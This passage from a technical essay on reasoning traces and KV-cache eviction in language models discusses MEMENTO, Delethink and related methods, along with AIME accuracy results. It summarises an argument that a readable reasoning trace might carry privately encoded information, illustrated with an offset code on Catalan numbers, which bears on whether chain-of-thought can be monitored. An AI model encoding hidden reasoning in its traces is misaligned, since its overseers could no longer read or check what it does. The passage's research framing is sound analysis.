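*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers a useful analogy for these results. It compares a reasoning model to a person who is solving a problem at a whiteboard and loses all memory every ten seconds. In each interval, the person can read the board and add one word. The writing must let them continue after the next reset, but it doesn't have to explain what they did and may use a private code.

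More formally, if $S_k$ is the text so far and $\mathcal M$ is the model, then

$$S_{k+1}=S_k\oplus\mathcal M(S_k)$$

where $\oplus$ means adding the new token to the end. The text is the state of the computation, meaning everything that the next step receives from the earlier ones. A reader who takes it as English may misunderstand what it does.

Levy and colleagues illustrate this with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. Each new number depends on all the previous ones, so a program that extends the list needs them, but a reader can't tell from them how the program calculates. The program could also add 10 to every number it writes and subtract 10 whenever it reads one. Its list would then be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and would work just as well. They don't show that language models use codes like this, but they argue that a readable trace doesn't rule it out.

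If wording carries private information, copying recent text exactly should be safer than summarizing it, because a summary could preserve every fact a human reader would notice and still lose something the model was using. Neither MEMENTO nor the restart experiments compare exact text with a summary closely enough to test this, because they differ in length, training and how far back the surviving text reaches.

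Levy and colleagues also write that the KV cache holds nothing beyond what the model could recompute from the tokens. This is true only while all the tokens are available. Once a block is evicted, the model can't recompute the vectors it formed while reading that block, so the cache holds state that the remaining text doesn't. In MEMENTO, two caches for exactly the same words can lead to quite different accuracy.

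### Has a model forgotten what it evicted?

Eviction stops a model from reading certain entries, which is weaker than making it forget what they said. The methods differ in how much else they leave behind:

| Method | Text left from the trace | Entries computed while deleted text was readable? |
|---|---|---|
| Random Attention | Recent text and a thin sample of older text | Yes |
| Prefix Sliding | The newest few thousand tokens | Yes |
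| Delethink | The first 100 tokens and the newest few thousand | No |
| MEMENTO | All mementos and the current block | Yes |
| MEMENTO with recomputed vectors | All mementos and the current block | No |

If accuracy holds up under Random Attention or Prefix Sliding, later steps may still have used information from the missing entries, either because the model had written it down again or because other entries also held it. Delethink rules out the second possibility, so its results are the strongest evidence here that recent text can be enough to continue from. Those results cover maths, science questions and short programs, with 4,000 to 8,000 tokens carried over. They don't show that the same models could also work without their recent text.

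Researchers could apply the same check to ordinary eviction by recomputing the kept entries from only the remaining words and seeing whether accuracy changes. With methods that keep scattered tokens, the remaining words would form a broken text, so a drop in accuracy would again be hard to interpret. The result would be easier to interpret for methods that keep continuous stretches, such as Prefix Sliding.

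A model can also lose accuracy without losing anything it can't replace. Kontonis and colleagues gave three models 64 attempts at each AIME problem from 2024 to 2026, with and without MEMENTO. On average, the share of problems solved at least once was only 2.6 percentage points lower with MEMENTO. The most common answer from two or three attempts with MEMENTO matched the accuracy of a single attempt by the original model. If a block had contained something irreplaceable, more attempts should have helped much less. It seems the models could usually work out what they had lost, but did so less reliably.
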